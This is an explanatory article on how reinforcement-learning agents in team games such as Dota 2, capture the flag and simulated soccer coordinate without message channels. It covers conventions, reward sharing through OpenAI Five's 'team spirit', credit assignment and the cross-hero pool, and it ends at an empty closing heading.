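# How game-playing agents trained as a team coordinate without sending messages

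## What does it mean for teammates to coordinate without communicating?

Game-playing agents are computer programs that control the characters in a game. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers trained teams of these agents to play the battle game Dota 2, capture the flag and simulated soccer. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team, OpenAI Five, defeated the Dota 2 world champions OG. Agents on these teams often coordinated their actions without a message channel, which is a designed path for sending one another signals that have no effect on the game itself. This is called implicit coordination.

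When a loose ball lies between two soccer teammates, one has to chase it while the other stays back. If both go, they leave space open behind them, and if neither does, an opponent gets the ball. Talking is only one of several quite different ways the teammates can settle who goes.

### How the players learn

The players learn by reinforcement learning. Each player tries actions and receives a number called the reward from the game (say, plus one when its team scores and minus one when it concedes). An algorithm then adjusts the player's policy, the rule that selects its next action based on what it has observed so far, so that actions that tended to lead to high reward become more likely. Here the policy is a neural network that takes measurements of the ball, the goals and the other players as input and outputs a command to accelerate, turn or kick.

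A player rarely sees the whole field. It may be facing the ball with its teammate behind it. Because of this partial observation, a good policy usually draws on the history of what the player has seen and done. For example, a teammate who was on the left a second ago is probably still there. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a policy that reacts only to the present observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with a memory.

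The players also need teammates and opponents to train with. In self-play, copies of the same policy fill these roles, so the network that moves the left player also moves the right player and both opponents, with each copy acting on its own view of the game. Teammates and opponents therefore improve at the same rate as the learner. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way in 1995, and Li and colleagues list Dota 2 among the later uses.

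### Four ways to settle a loose ball

Suppose two players can see the ball and each other, and the ball is clearly nearer the player on the left. They can follow a rule such as "the nearer one goes" without communicating, because both work out the same answer from the same facts. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) explains that these facts must be common knowledge: both players know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. If the left player can see the right player but the right player is looking the other way, the left player cannot count on a matching decision. When players can reliably see whatever is in their field of view, and know each other's fields of view, they share common knowledge whenever they see each other. The paper includes robot soccer as one of its examples. Players who coordinate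 this way can also act immediately, since neither has to wait for the other to do something.

If the ball is exactly halfway between the two players, distance no longer decides who takes it. The rule "the left player takes it" does, provided both players follow it, and "the right player takes it" would work too. A rule like this is a convention, a way of acting that works because teammates share it, although another would have worked as well. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. His 1969 account treats conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve coordination problems, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view in philosophy. One of Lewis's examples was a dropped phone call. If both people redial at once, neither gets through, so it helps if everyone in town expects the original caller to redial. Lewis's theory requires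 no agreement, spoken or tacit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. That makes it a good fit for neural networks, which can end up with matching habits without ever agreeing on them.

A third possibility is that the right player takes a step back towards its own goal, and the left player's policy responds to that step by going for the ball. The step is then both an ordinary soccer move and a signal. Goodman (2018), in *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels*, built a game in which agents could signal only through their moves. Two learning agents entered a tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, alongside scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat. The winner collected everybody's points and the team shared the prize, so one teammate could gain by helping the other win. But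 the agents could not see whom they were playing, and any move they used as a signal also earned or lost points. Training consistently produced agents that won the tournament.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observe that signals of this kind are hard to learn for complicated tasks and usually take several time steps to complete, by which time an opponent may have the ball.

Finally, one player can shout "mine!". The shout does not move the ball or block anyone, so it needs a message channel. Amato makes the same distinction between implicit communication, which uses the game's ordinary actions and observations, and explicit communication, which has its own actions. The distinction is more about design than mathematics, since one can always rewrite a channel as a few extra actions for the sender and observations for the receiver.

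When one player runs and the other stays, a spectator cannot tell from a single successful play whether the pair coordinated using the ball's position, a habit, a feint or a shout.

### The formal version

The standard model goes by the name of decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In it, as Amato sets it out, all the agents receive one joint reward but each acts on its own history. Write h₁ for everything the left player has observed and done so far, a₁ for its next action, and π₁(a₁ | h₁) for the probability that its policy picks that action after that history. Use the subscript 2 for the right player. Without a channel, the policy of the pair is a product:

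π(a₁, a₂ | h₁, h₂) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂)

The left player's factor does not depend on the right player's history. A central controller moving both players could use both histories, giving π₁(a₁ | h₁, h₂). With a message channel, the left player can use its own history and the messages m₂ it has received from the right player, giving π₁(a₁ | h₁, m₂), and each policy must also choose what to send. If messages arrived instantly and without noise, and sending them carried no penalty, the players could share everything they observed and play as well as a centrally controlled pair.

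The product form is a real restriction, but it still allows players to coordinate. Suppose two players have identical policies, nothing in their histories tells them apart, and each goes for the ball with probability p. The chance that exactly one goes is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. If instead the left player always goes and the right player never does, the pair succeeds every time, and their joint policy is still a product. This requires somebody, or some training process, to have chosen the two policies to fit each other before the match.

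Two players trained by self-play with a single network use the same function, but they can still behave differently because their histories differ, as when one stands on the left and the other on the right. Designers can also give each copy of the network an index number as input.

Teammates can also coordinate through a shared source of randomness. Suppose both players carry the same list of random coin tosses and follow the rule that the left player goes on heads and the right player goes on tails. Each player goes half the time, and exactly one goes each time, but an opponent who hasn't seen the list can't predict which. Given the list, the players' choices are still independent, but to anyone without it they look correlated. The players need to get the same list before the match and send no messages during it.

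### Four claims inside "no communication"

When researchers write that agents play "without communication", they may be making any of four claims:

- There is no designed channel. The players have no action or input whose job is to carry messages between teammates.
- No information passes between the networks during play. Nothing that one player's network computes goes straight into another's, and whatever a player learns about its teammate arrives through its own view of the game.
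- There is no prior agreement. The players bring no common rule to the match about who does what.
- There is no shared training. Each policy took shape apart from the other, and the two have never played together.

In practice, one of these can be true of a team without the others. A team might have no chat function while a program behind the scenes pools what all its players see, which would fit the claim about channels but not the one about networks. Two engineers who train their players separately might write "left goes first" into both, giving the players a prior agreement without any shared training. The wording "through its own view of the game" matters because Goodman's agents did pass information to each other through their moves.

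A team in simulated soccer can meet the claims about channels and networks but fail the other two. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to play two against two. Every twentieth of a second, each player received 93 numbers describing its own body, the ball, the goals and corners, and the position, velocity and orientation of the other players. None of these numbers was a message, and each policy was a function of the agent's own past observations and actions. However, the four players in each training match were drawn at random from one population of 32. In this method, called population-based training, many agents train at once with and against each other, while altered copies of stronger agents replace weaker ones. Two teammates might therefore have played together many times before, and their networks might descend from the same ancestor.

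Goodman also put together agents from separate training runs and found that they could still collude, because the agents in each run had learned much the same code of moves. This nearly satisfies all four claims, but the game was very small, with two possible moves, and the agents had all learned by the same method.

### Training as a form of agreement

The simplest way for training to supply an agreement is through shared parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network, and in cooperative learning all the agents commonly use one set. The left and right players' experience then updates the same network. After training, each player follows the same rule as its teammate, and the algorithm has tuned that rule for matches in which the teammate follows it too. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues include in the group's common knowledge the random seeds that all agents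 hold before play and the policy parameters that they exchange during training. Their definition does not settle whether a network uses this knowledge to predict its teammate.

Centralised training goes further. While the agents are learning, the algorithm may use anything that helps, including both players' views, the true state of the game and the other agents' policies. During the match each player is on its own. One simple method, value decomposition networks, works as follows. Each player's network gives a score to each action open to it, and during training the algorithm adds up the scores of the actions that the players chose:

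Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

It then adjusts both networks so that the sum comes closer to the reward the team later collects. If both players chase the loose ball and the opponents score, the sum was too high, and the correction lowers the score for chasing in both networks. After training, the sum is no longer needed, and each player takes its own highest-scoring action. The player that stays back does so because training took its teammate's view into account, although it has no access to that view during the match. Li and colleagues found that this approach, centralised training followed by decentralised execution, was dominant across the games they reviewed.

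This mostly holds even when each agent learns only from its own observations. Amato stresses that methods called decentralised training still assume that all the agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same matches. Without these conditions, the methods that have convergence guarantees lose them, and performance can suffer. For one basic family of methods, the separate updates add up to the same step as a joint update. The soccer agents of Liu and colleagues belong at this decentralised end. Each treated the others as part of its environment, although they were all learning on the same pitch.

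### The locker-room agreement

Robot soccer had a hand-written version of this in the 1990s. *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (Stone and Veloso, 1999) describes a simulated team whose programs could communicate freely before the game or at half-time, but very little during play. All 22 players on the field shared one unreliable channel, and each could hear at most one message every 200 milliseconds but could act every 100. Stone and Veloso's solution was a set of protocols "remembered identically by all agents", which they called a locker-room agreement.

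The agreement covered changes of formation. The team began in a 4-4-2, meaning four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards. If it was behind by at least as many goals as there were minutes left, it switched to an attacking 3-3-4, and if it was ahead by that margin, to a very defensive 8-2-0. Every player could track the score and the clock, so they could all switch at the same moment without a message.

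The agreement also included set-plays for situations such as corner kicks. The referee's announcement triggered the set-play, and each player chose its position by finding the assignment that required the least total movement. To test these plans, Stone and Veloso gave them to one of two teams whose players otherwise behaved identically. The team with set-plays won 28 of 38 games and lost 5, scoring 187 goals to 108. This is good evidence that a plan fixed in advance can provide much of a team's coordination, at least when the same situations recur.

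Even the messages depended on the agreement, which set their format, their meaning and a code to stop opponents from replaying old messages. Similarly, shouting "mine!" helps only if a teammate already knows what it means.

A trained team's equivalent of the locker-room agreement is in its network's parameters, and no engineer wrote it down. Stone and Veloso could look up the rule that put their players in an 8-2-0 formation, but a researcher who wants to know why a trained player left the ball to its teammate has to watch the team play or experiment on it.

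## Why do agents trained only to beat an opponent help their teammates?

Reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to high reward, so a player learns to help its teammate only if helping tends to raise the player's own reward. Designers of a team game can arrange this by rewarding every player when the team does well, but a shared reward doesn't show which players' actions earned it.

### One result for 100,000 actions

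Dota 2 is a contest between two teams of five. Each player controls one character, or hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that a match lasts about 45 minutes, during which each hero controlled by OpenAI Five acts roughly 20,000 times. The team therefore takes roughly 100,000 actions for a single win or loss. Suppose two heroes win the match with an ambush in minute 12 while a third wanders without contributing. If all five receive the same reward, the algorithm makes both the ambush and the wandering more likely.

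This is the problem of credit assignment, which *LangMARL* (2026) defines as deriving "agent-specific learning signals from a shared team reward". The errors cancel out over enough matches, since the third hero will also wander in matches that the team loses. But larger teams tend to need more matches, because each extra teammate adds its own good and bad luck to everyone's reward.

The alternative to a shared reward is to reward each hero only for its own achievements, such as the gold it collects and the enemies it kills. The reward then clearly reflects the hero's own actions, but gives it no reason to die protecting a teammate. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, call this trade-off a reward dilemma. Agents learn faster from separate rewards but may fail to cooperate, while shared rewards add noise that grows with the number of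 agents.

### Team spirit

Berner and colleagues mixed the two. They listed about twenty events that human players generally consider good or bad and attached a number to each. Some of these numbers go to the whole team, so that every hero receives 5 for a win and 4.5 for destroying a third-tier tower. Others go to one hero: dying costs it 1, and each unit of gold it collects brings 0.006. The sum is the hero's own reward. A number between 0 and 1, which OpenAI named team spirit (t below), then sets how much of it the hero shares:

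rᵢ = (1 − t) × (hero i's own reward) + t × (average own reward of the five heroes)

At t = 0 each hero keeps what it earns, and at t = 1 all five receive the same amount.

In an invented example, one hero attacks a stronger group of enemies and dies, which gives it a reward of −1. The distraction lets a teammate collect 4, and the other three heroes get nothing. The five individual rewards average 0.6. If the first hero had stayed away, every hero would have received 0.

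| Team spirit | Hero that dies | Hero that collects 4 | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.52 | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The team's total is 3 in every row, because team spirit only moves reward between heroes. The hero that dies receives −1 + 1.6t, where t is team spirit, so it gains from the sacrifice only when t is above 0.625.

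Even at t = 0.8, training discourages some sacrifices that would benefit the team. If a hero loses 1 unit of reward and its teammates gain g in total, training rewards the sacrifice when 0.8 × (g − 1)/5 is greater than 0.2, so g must exceed 2.25. At t = 0.3, g must exceed about 12.7. The threshold falls to 1 only at t = 1.

In a post about an early version, OpenAI (2018) quoted the Dota commentator Blitz, who said the system felt like "five selfless players". The heroes play this way without any selfless motive because each one learns to increase its own reward, and the designers' formula includes its teammates' gains in that reward.

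The table of events, as well as team spirit, made helping worthwhile, because people who knew the game had built many incentives for teamwork into it. Destroying a tower rewards all five heroes whatever the value of t, so a hero that dies to bring down a third-tier tower gains a net reward of 3.5 even at t = 0.

### Learning to fight before learning to share

Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted t = 1, since a team wins or loses together, but they started lower to give the heroes a clear signal while they learned to fight. At t = 0.3, a hero's own reward has a weight of 0.76 in what it receives, and each teammate's has a weight of 0.06. At t = 1, all five weights are 0.2, and most of the variation in what a hero receives comes from what its teammates did.

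In the main training run, from June 2018 to April 2019, team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1.0. In the earlier version described in OpenAI's post, it went from 0 to 1. In a repeat run, called Rerun, it started to rise around day 13 and went from 0.3 to 0.8. The researchers had planned to continue to 1.0, but Rerun matched the main run's skill before then, and it went on to win over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Evidently a team can play at that level without having shared its rewards completely. This doesn't show that 0.8 is a better setting than 1.0, because Rerun also had the final version of the game and the network from its first day, while the main run had to adapt to some twenty changes.

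Berner and colleagues ran the one direct test of team spirit, which covered only early training. They trained separate teams with different values of team spirit (t) and compared how quickly each reached a given skill rating. On their scale, random play scores 0, a simple hand-written program about 105, and the version that beat OG 254. A gap of 8.3 points means the stronger side wins about 80% of games. The team with t = 0 learned fastest below a rating of 125, but the team with t = 0.5 was the fastest to reach 150 and 175.

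The most useful amount of sharing increased with skill, as the argument about noise predicts, but the test stopped far below championship level. The researchers hypothesized that t = 1 helps late in training because it matches the real goal, but they did not test this.

They also tried drawing team spirit at random for each game from four values and telling the heroes which one applied. They hoped the heroes would learn different styles from a mixture of selfless and selfish games. After a short period they decided it wasn't helping and went back to a single value.

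A problem in Rerun suggests that sharing rewards may sometimes make learning steadier. The team got worse when its heroes began using an item called Divine Rapier. A hero drops the Rapier when it dies, and any hero on either team can pick it up, so a lot of value can suddenly pass from one hero to another. The main run did not have this problem. Berner and colleagues suspect this was because they added the Rapier to that run only after team spirit had reached 1, but they did not check.

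### Making the opponent count

If heroes earn reward for collecting gold, two teams could both do well by leaving each other alone. To prevent this, the designers subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. If every hero on both sides collects gold worth 2, each ends up with 2 − 2 = 0, so heroes can gain only by doing better than the other side.

The subtraction gives teammates another common interest. When an enemy hero dies and loses 1, the enemy average falls by 0.2, so each of the five teammates gains 0.2, no matter who made the kill. This holds at any level of team spirit.

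Heroes grow much stronger during a match and collect far more reward near the end, so Berner and colleagues also multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, the penalty for dying has fallen from 1 to about 0.22 while a win is still worth 5, so a hero loses much less reward by dying to help its team win.

The project came closest to training agents only to beat an opponent in a small experiment, where the researchers removed the table of events and rewarded the heroes only for winning or losing. Team spirit makes no difference with this reward, because all five heroes receive the same amount. The team learned much more slowly than the usual version, but it reached a rating of 155 and consistently beat the hand-written program. Judging by its games, it played the opening less well than the usual version but had learned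 to coordinate fights late in the game. It is unknown whether agents trained this way could have become champions.

### Rewards that evolve

If a hand-written reward table is wrong, the players learn the wrong thing. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, let training adjust the table. Their agents played capture the flag in teams of two, in a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. A player scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and is sent back to its own base. The team with more captures after five minutes, or 4,500 actions per player, wins.

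The reward table covered 13 events. Seven concerned the player itself, such as capturing a flag or getting tagged. Three were for a teammate capturing, picking up or returning a flag, and three were for opponents doing the same. Quake's standard scoring gives a player 6 points for its own capture, 5 for its teammate's and 2 for tagging an opponent who has the flag, but nothing when a teammate picks up or returns a flag. In the new system, each agent had its own value for every event. The starting values were random in size, between 0.1 and 10, but the researchers chose the signs, making a teammate's flag events positive and the opponents' negative.

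The values then changed through population-based training, which works on two timescales. From match to match, reinforcement learning adjusts each agent's policy to earn more of that agent's internal reward. On the longer timescale, agents compete for survival:

1. Thirty agents train at once, in matches that mix agents of similar skill as teammates and opponents.
2. From time to time the program compares an agent with another from the population. Using match results, it estimates how a team of two copies of one would fare against two copies of the other.
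3. If the estimate is lopsided enough (the paper gives a threshold of 70%), the weaker agent takes over the stronger one's network, reward values and training settings.
4. Each inherited value has a 5% chance of moving up or down by a fifth, and the agent plays at least 1,000 games before it can change again.

Only winning determines which agents are replaced. An agent whose internal reward for its own captures is so high that it never defends might collect plenty of reward and still be replaced because its teams lose. Evolution changed each reward value by a fifth up or down, which could alter its size but not its sign. The reward for a teammate's capture therefore stayed positive, and the agents did not have to discover that such a capture is good.

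The comparison in step 2 is also limited because it treats a team's strength as the sum of its members' ratings, so it cannot show that two particular agents play well together but badly with everyone else. It favours agents that help a wide range of teammates to win.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared the result with simpler methods. A self-play agent rewarded only for the final result learned nothing, unlike the Dota 2 team. When rewarded with Quake's standard points, it did learn, but levelled off below strong human players, whom the full system clearly surpassed. We can't attribute all of that advantage to the evolved rewards, because the full system also trained in a population and had a more elaborate memory.

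### From chasing the ball to playing the match

Liu and colleagues' two-a-side soccer agents evolved values for only four rewards: scoring, conceding, running towards the ball and sending the ball towards the opponents' goal. None of them is specifically about the teammate. The reward for running towards the ball even works against teamwork, because it rewards both teammates for going after the same loose ball. It was included to get learning started, because a player that moves at random almost never scores but often moves towards the ball.

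As training went on, the weight on chasing the ball shrank quickly relative to the other rewards. The penalty for conceding a goal fell towards zero at first and rose again near the end, so the agents learned to attack and then to defend. Liu and colleagues also let evolution decide how far ahead the agents should look when valuing each reward. This horizon grew longer for goals and became short for chasing the ball. In line with these changes, the players at first ran straight at the ball and crowded around it, and later spread out.

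Selection by match results moved these agents away from a selfish reward without any designer telling them to cooperate. The published comparison does not show whether the players became a team because the chasing reward faded. Every run with that reward also had evolution, so we can't tell how the players would have behaved had its weight stayed the same. Agents also inherit reward values together with a network, so a value may spread through the population simply because it came with a good player.

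### Dividing the credit more finely

In the invented Dota 2 case, full team spirit gives the hero that died 0.6, the same as each of the three that did nothing. A finer method would reward each hero for its marginal contribution, which is what the team would have lost without it. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes such rewards as difference rewards. Without the hero that died, the team's total would have been 0 instead of 3, so that hero gets 3. Without the hero that collected 4, the sacrifice would have gained nothing and the total would have been −1, so that hero gets 4. The total would have been the same without any one of the idle heroes, so they each get 0.

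The match without the hero never took place, so somebody has to simulate or estimate it. The amounts also add up to 7, although the team earned only 3. The Shapley value, from game theory, corrects the total by averaging what each hero adds over all the orders in which the heroes could have joined. The hero that died then gets 1, its teammate 2 and the others 0. *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values as a reference for interpreting its results but avoids estimating absolute amounts. Instead, a large multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, compares two agents at a time and judges which contributed more. A program combines these judgements into a ranking, which it converts into extra reward.

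Le and Ta instead use timing to decide which rewards to share. If a hero acts at one end of the map and a teammate wins a fight at the other end a second later, the action can't have caused the win. Their method therefore counts a teammate's reward towards an agent's action only from the moment the action could have affected that teammate, directly or through others. Team spirit applies the same proportion to everybody, while this method shares rewards according to who could have influenced whom. When everyone constantly affects everyone else, it becomes the same as ordinary shared reward.

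To find out who affects whom, Le and Ta train a network to guess one agent's action from what happened to another. If seeing the second agent's next situation makes the guess noticeably better, the first agent probably influenced it. On a foraging benchmark, one standard learning algorithm scored 0.89 with this method, against 0.66 with separate rewards and 0.68 with shared ones. A second algorithm scored 0.85, against 0.58 and 0.77. The method brought no improvement on SMAClite, a combat game. Le and Ta note that their test for influence may fail when agents affect each other more through their positions than through their actions. They also note that it assumes each agent can tell from its own situation who might affect it.

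Other work studies the same problem in teams of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) addresses free-riding, where an agent receives the joint reward while the others do the work. Working out what would have happened without each agent takes a lot of computation when every answer is a long text, so the method uses estimates that require less, often based on answers already generated. *COSAC* (2026) deals with agents that work one after another, where an early agent deserves credit for its effect on later ones as well as for its own contribution.

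### A motive to help is not a plan

Better credit helps an agent learn whether its action helped, but it doesn't determine in advance which agent should act. Suppose two heroes in the invented case could make the sacrifice and only one is needed. At t = 1, everyone receives 0.6 if one goes, 0.4 if both go and 0 if neither does. The two heroes have identical interests and their reward is the same whichever one goes, so they need something else to decide between them, such as their positions, a convention or a signal.

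Identical interests don't guarantee a good outcome either. Suppose instead that a hero attacking alone achieves nothing and dies, while two attacking together lose 1 each but let the team collect 8. A lone attack then gives everyone −0.2, and a joint attack gives everyone 1.2. If both heroes have learned to stay at home, one that tries attacking alone lowers the whole team's reward, so it learns to stay at home again.

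Berner and colleagues saw something similar at one stage, when their heroes tended to stay together in one of the map's three lanes and fight whoever came along. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. The researchers then assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and penalised them for leaving, but this showed little benefit in a later comparison.

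Liu and colleagues point to another problem with team rewards, which Matthew Hausknecht observed in 2016. When one agent learns to play reasonably well before its teammate does, the teammate's exploration mostly gets in the way, so the shared reward discourages the teammate from exploring.

### When interests differ

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) classifies situations by how far the agents' interests agree. Under pure common interest, anything that raises one agent's payoff also raises the others', while under pure conflict it lowers them. Mixed motives cover the broad range in between. The paper places teammates in Dota 2 and capture the flag under pure common interest.

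Teammates' interests are fully aligned in the game, but not quite in training. With a weight of t = 0.8 on the team's average reward, a sacrifice that loses a hero 1 point of reward and gains its teammates 2 in total is good for the team but bad for the hero. The designers could remove this conflict by setting t to 1, but nobody can do the same for two companies or two drivers.

Teammates can easily end up with mixed motives. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of footballers who want their team to win but also want to score personally. These aims mostly agree, since goals help the team. The review then adds a large bribe, offered by the opposing manager to the first player to score an own goal. Every player now stands to gain by betraying the team, so knowing the best team strategy doesn't help.

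Dafoe and colleagues describe a milder case on the road. One car wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and another would make room if it could be sure that the first would keep moving and not stay in its lane, so the first car needs a way to make a believable promise. OpenAI Five's heroes didn't need such promises at t = 1. A hero could leave gold to a teammate without being assured of anything in return, because the formula already gave it a fifth of the value. Problems of trust, deception and commitment arise only when motives are mixed, so success in these team games is very weak evidence that agents could handle them. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the fully cooperative setting "a particularly easy case" for this reason.

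Training methods from games of pure conflict, such as poker, may still be useful in games with mixed motives. Dafoe and colleagues mention counterfactual regret minimisation, a technique from poker research that others later used to improve learning in these mixed-motive games.

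## How did OpenAI Five's heroes act as a team in Dota 2?

The Dota 2 map is a square with the two teams' bases in opposite corners. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and soldiers called creeps march along them automatically. Heroes earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that make them stronger. A team must constantly choose between spreading out to collect gold from all three lanes and gathering its heroes to fight or destroy a tower.

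Each team can see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, but all five players share that view. If one hero spots an enemy in the top lane, its teammates get the same information immediately, wherever they are. Heroes therefore rarely miss what a teammate sees, unlike soccer players, who may be facing the wrong way. This makes it easier to coordinate without messages.

Berner and colleagues simplified parts of the game. They limited OpenAI Five to 17 of the 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written programs bought the items and ran the courier, a unit that carries them from the shop to the heroes.

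One of these programs also divided some of the work. On human teams, the heroes who will end the match poorest usually buy the items that everyone shares, and the designers wrote this custom into the code. A small network predicted how each hero's wealth would rank within the team, and the program used the ranking to pick the buyers.

### One decision, five times over

Five copies of one network control the five heroes. The game runs at 30 frames per second and the copies act on every fourth frame, so each makes 7.5 decisions per second. A decision goes as follows:

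1. Each copy receives about 16,000 values describing the game. They cover up to 189 units and include each unit's position and health and, for heroes, which abilities are ready to use.
2. The copy condenses these values into a single list of numbers and adds a code for the hero it controls.
3. The list goes into the copy's memory, a layer called an LSTM, which carries information from one decision to the next. All five copies have the same parameters, but each has its own memory.
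4. The copy calculates a probability for each available action and draws one action according to these probabilities. The action might be to attack, together with the unit to attack.

The game continues while the copies calculate, so a hero reacts to a new event after 167 to 267 milliseconds.

Nearly all of the 16,000 values are the same for all five heroes. Suppose an enemy with little health comes near two of the team's heroes, one that can freeze it in place and one that can do a lot of damage. Both heroes' copies of the network receive the enemy's health, both heroes' positions and the state of their abilities. If the network has learned to output "freeze" when given the first hero's code and "attack" when given the second's, the two heroes act at the same time, without either waiting for the other to start.

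Players that can't communicate must each act on their own history, but the five heroes are controlled by copies of the same network and their histories are almost identical, so teammates can be predictable without sending messages. A central controller moving all five heroes would have very little extra information. Its one advantage would be that it could sample the five actions together. If a copy gives equal probability to attacking and retreating, its teammates' copies can't know which action it will sample.

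Training only requires the network to choose actions that work well with what its teammates usually do, so it doesn't have to predict their actions. It could predict them in principle, since it has their parameters and nearly all their inputs.

The heroes adapted to their teammates' habits, as an early mistake with the buyback action shows. Buyback brings a dead hero back into the game, and a hand-written program originally controlled it. When Berner and colleagues gave control to the network, it at first used buyback worse than the program had. The heroes then adjusted their whole strategy to matches in which allies and enemies often misused buyback, and the team's overall skill fell. To avoid this, the researchers gradually raised the share of training games that included a new action from none to all.

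The heroes did not always have the same teammates, because each training team was five heroes chosen at random from those available. With 17 heroes, there are 6,188 possible teams. The same network always controlled the heroes, but any division of labour it learned had to work for many combinations of them.

Alex Irpan, a researcher outside the project, had expected the heroes to need at least a feed of one another's actions, but wrote in June 2018 that the game state already gave them most of this information. A teammate that has changed position must have moved. If it has lost mana, the energy that powers abilities, and one of its abilities has just become unavailable, it must have used that ability. Berner and colleagues also list among the inputs whether a hero is teleporting and where to, so its teammates can prepare before it arrives.

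### A connection between the networks

In its June 2018 post, OpenAI wrote that the system had no "explicit communication channel between the heroes' neural networks". But the final version did connect the networks, through a step called the cross-hero pool, which Berner and colleagues describe in an appendix.

The pool changes each copy's list of numbers just before the list enters that copy's memory. For each position in the first quarter of the list, it takes the largest of the five copies' numbers and gives it to all five. If the copies have 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0.4 in one position, all five continue with 0.9. The rest of each list is unchanged. Each hero's action therefore depends partly on numbers calculated by its teammates' copies.

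OpenAI's network diagrams explain the apparent contradiction. The 6 June diagram, which covers the version in the post, shows no pooling across players (OpenAI, 2018). The 6 August diagram shows 512 of 2,048 numbers, again a quarter, pooled across players (OpenAI, 2018). The designers therefore added the pool between those dates. The June statement was accurate when OpenAI made it, but it doesn't describe the team that beat OG.

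The pool may have been a way to share information that each copy had previously received directly, though OpenAI doesn't give this as the reason for the change. In the June diagram, the inputs for each unit included its distance from all the allied heroes. In the August diagram, they included its distance from only the hero that the copy controlled.

In the final version, these are the main inputs that differed between heroes:

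| Input | What it contains | Could teammates know it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby map | Height of the ground, where a hero can walk, creeps, and spells covering an area | Partly, since all five receive the positions of visible creeps |
| Previous action | The hero's last action and its target | Often, once the action has a visible effect |
| Relative position | Direction and distance from the hero to each unit | Yes, from the shared positions |
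| Attacks | Whether the hero is attacking a unit or under attack from it, and when a projectile will arrive | Partly, from movement, facing and changes in health |

The previous action is probably the most useful information the pool could pass on. When a hero orders an attack on a particular enemy, its teammates could receive some information about that choice at their next decision, before the attack lands. The pool comes before the memory, so it can't pass on a hero's plans directly. But the hero's memory influences its actions, so the pool could still pass on some information about those plans indirectly.

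The copies could also, in principle, have developed a private code. At every decision, a copy outputs more details than the game uses. For instance, it may select a target unit even when its chosen action is only to move. If the previous action that went into the pool included those unused details, they could have carried messages without affecting the game. But Berner and colleagues left the unused details out of the training updates, so training had no direct way to turn them into signals.

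The final team had no action for sending messages, but the copies of the network that controlled its heroes did share information during play by pooling some of their numbers. How much this helped is unknown, because Berner and colleagues never trained a team without the inputs that differ between heroes. Without those inputs, pooling would add nothing new, since each copy could calculate its teammates' numbers for itself. Berner and colleagues say the inputs may not be needed at all.

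The June version is the best evidence that the heroes could coordinate without the pool. It decisively beat a team of OpenAI employees, a team of strong players from the audience and a team from Valve, which makes Dota 2. It also won two of its first three games against each of two stronger teams that trained together, one amateur and one semi-professional. Blitz's praise for its "selfless" teamwork also dates from this period. There is no similar evidence at the level of the world champions.

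### What the teamwork looked like

According to OpenAI, the heroes wandered around the map at the start of training. After several hours they began to work the lanes and fight over the middle of the map, and after several days they were moving between lanes to gain an advantage. With more training they learned to push as a group of five.

By June 2018 the team was also setting up ambushes and gathering to take towers before its opponents could organise a response. It repeatedly gave up its own safest side lane to control the enemy's safest lane. OpenAI noted that professional teams had arrived at the same strategy only in the previous few years.

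Some of this style came from a special rule in the early matches that gave each hero its own invulnerable courier. A normal team shares one courier, which can die. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the extra couriers delivered a constant supply of healing items, so the heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have to go home to recover. Their constant group attacks therefore don't show that they had found the best way to play the ordinary game. OpenAI switched to a single courier in August 2018, six days before publishing that post.

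Group fights remained important, but the team became more selective about when to fight. Berner and colleagues report that early versions fought in large groups instead of gathering resources for later. This won some games in under 20 minutes, but the team could not recover if it fell behind. Later versions pressed their advantage when ahead and avoided fights and collected gold when behind.

The way heroes shared resources also changed. In June 2018, OpenAI found that the team gave a lot of early gold and experience to support heroes, which human teams usually prioritize last. Later the team began to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do. Both arrangements require some heroes to leave gold for others.

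The final team still moved heroes back and forth across the map much more often than human teams, which tend to give each hero an area and change it only occasionally. This could be because five copies of one network can rearrange themselves without discussion, while humans have to agree on a change or notice it. Nobody tested this explanation. Berner and colleagues also caution that the team's style is hard to analyse rigorously and was probably influenced by the hand-written rewards.

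### Five heroes in one lane

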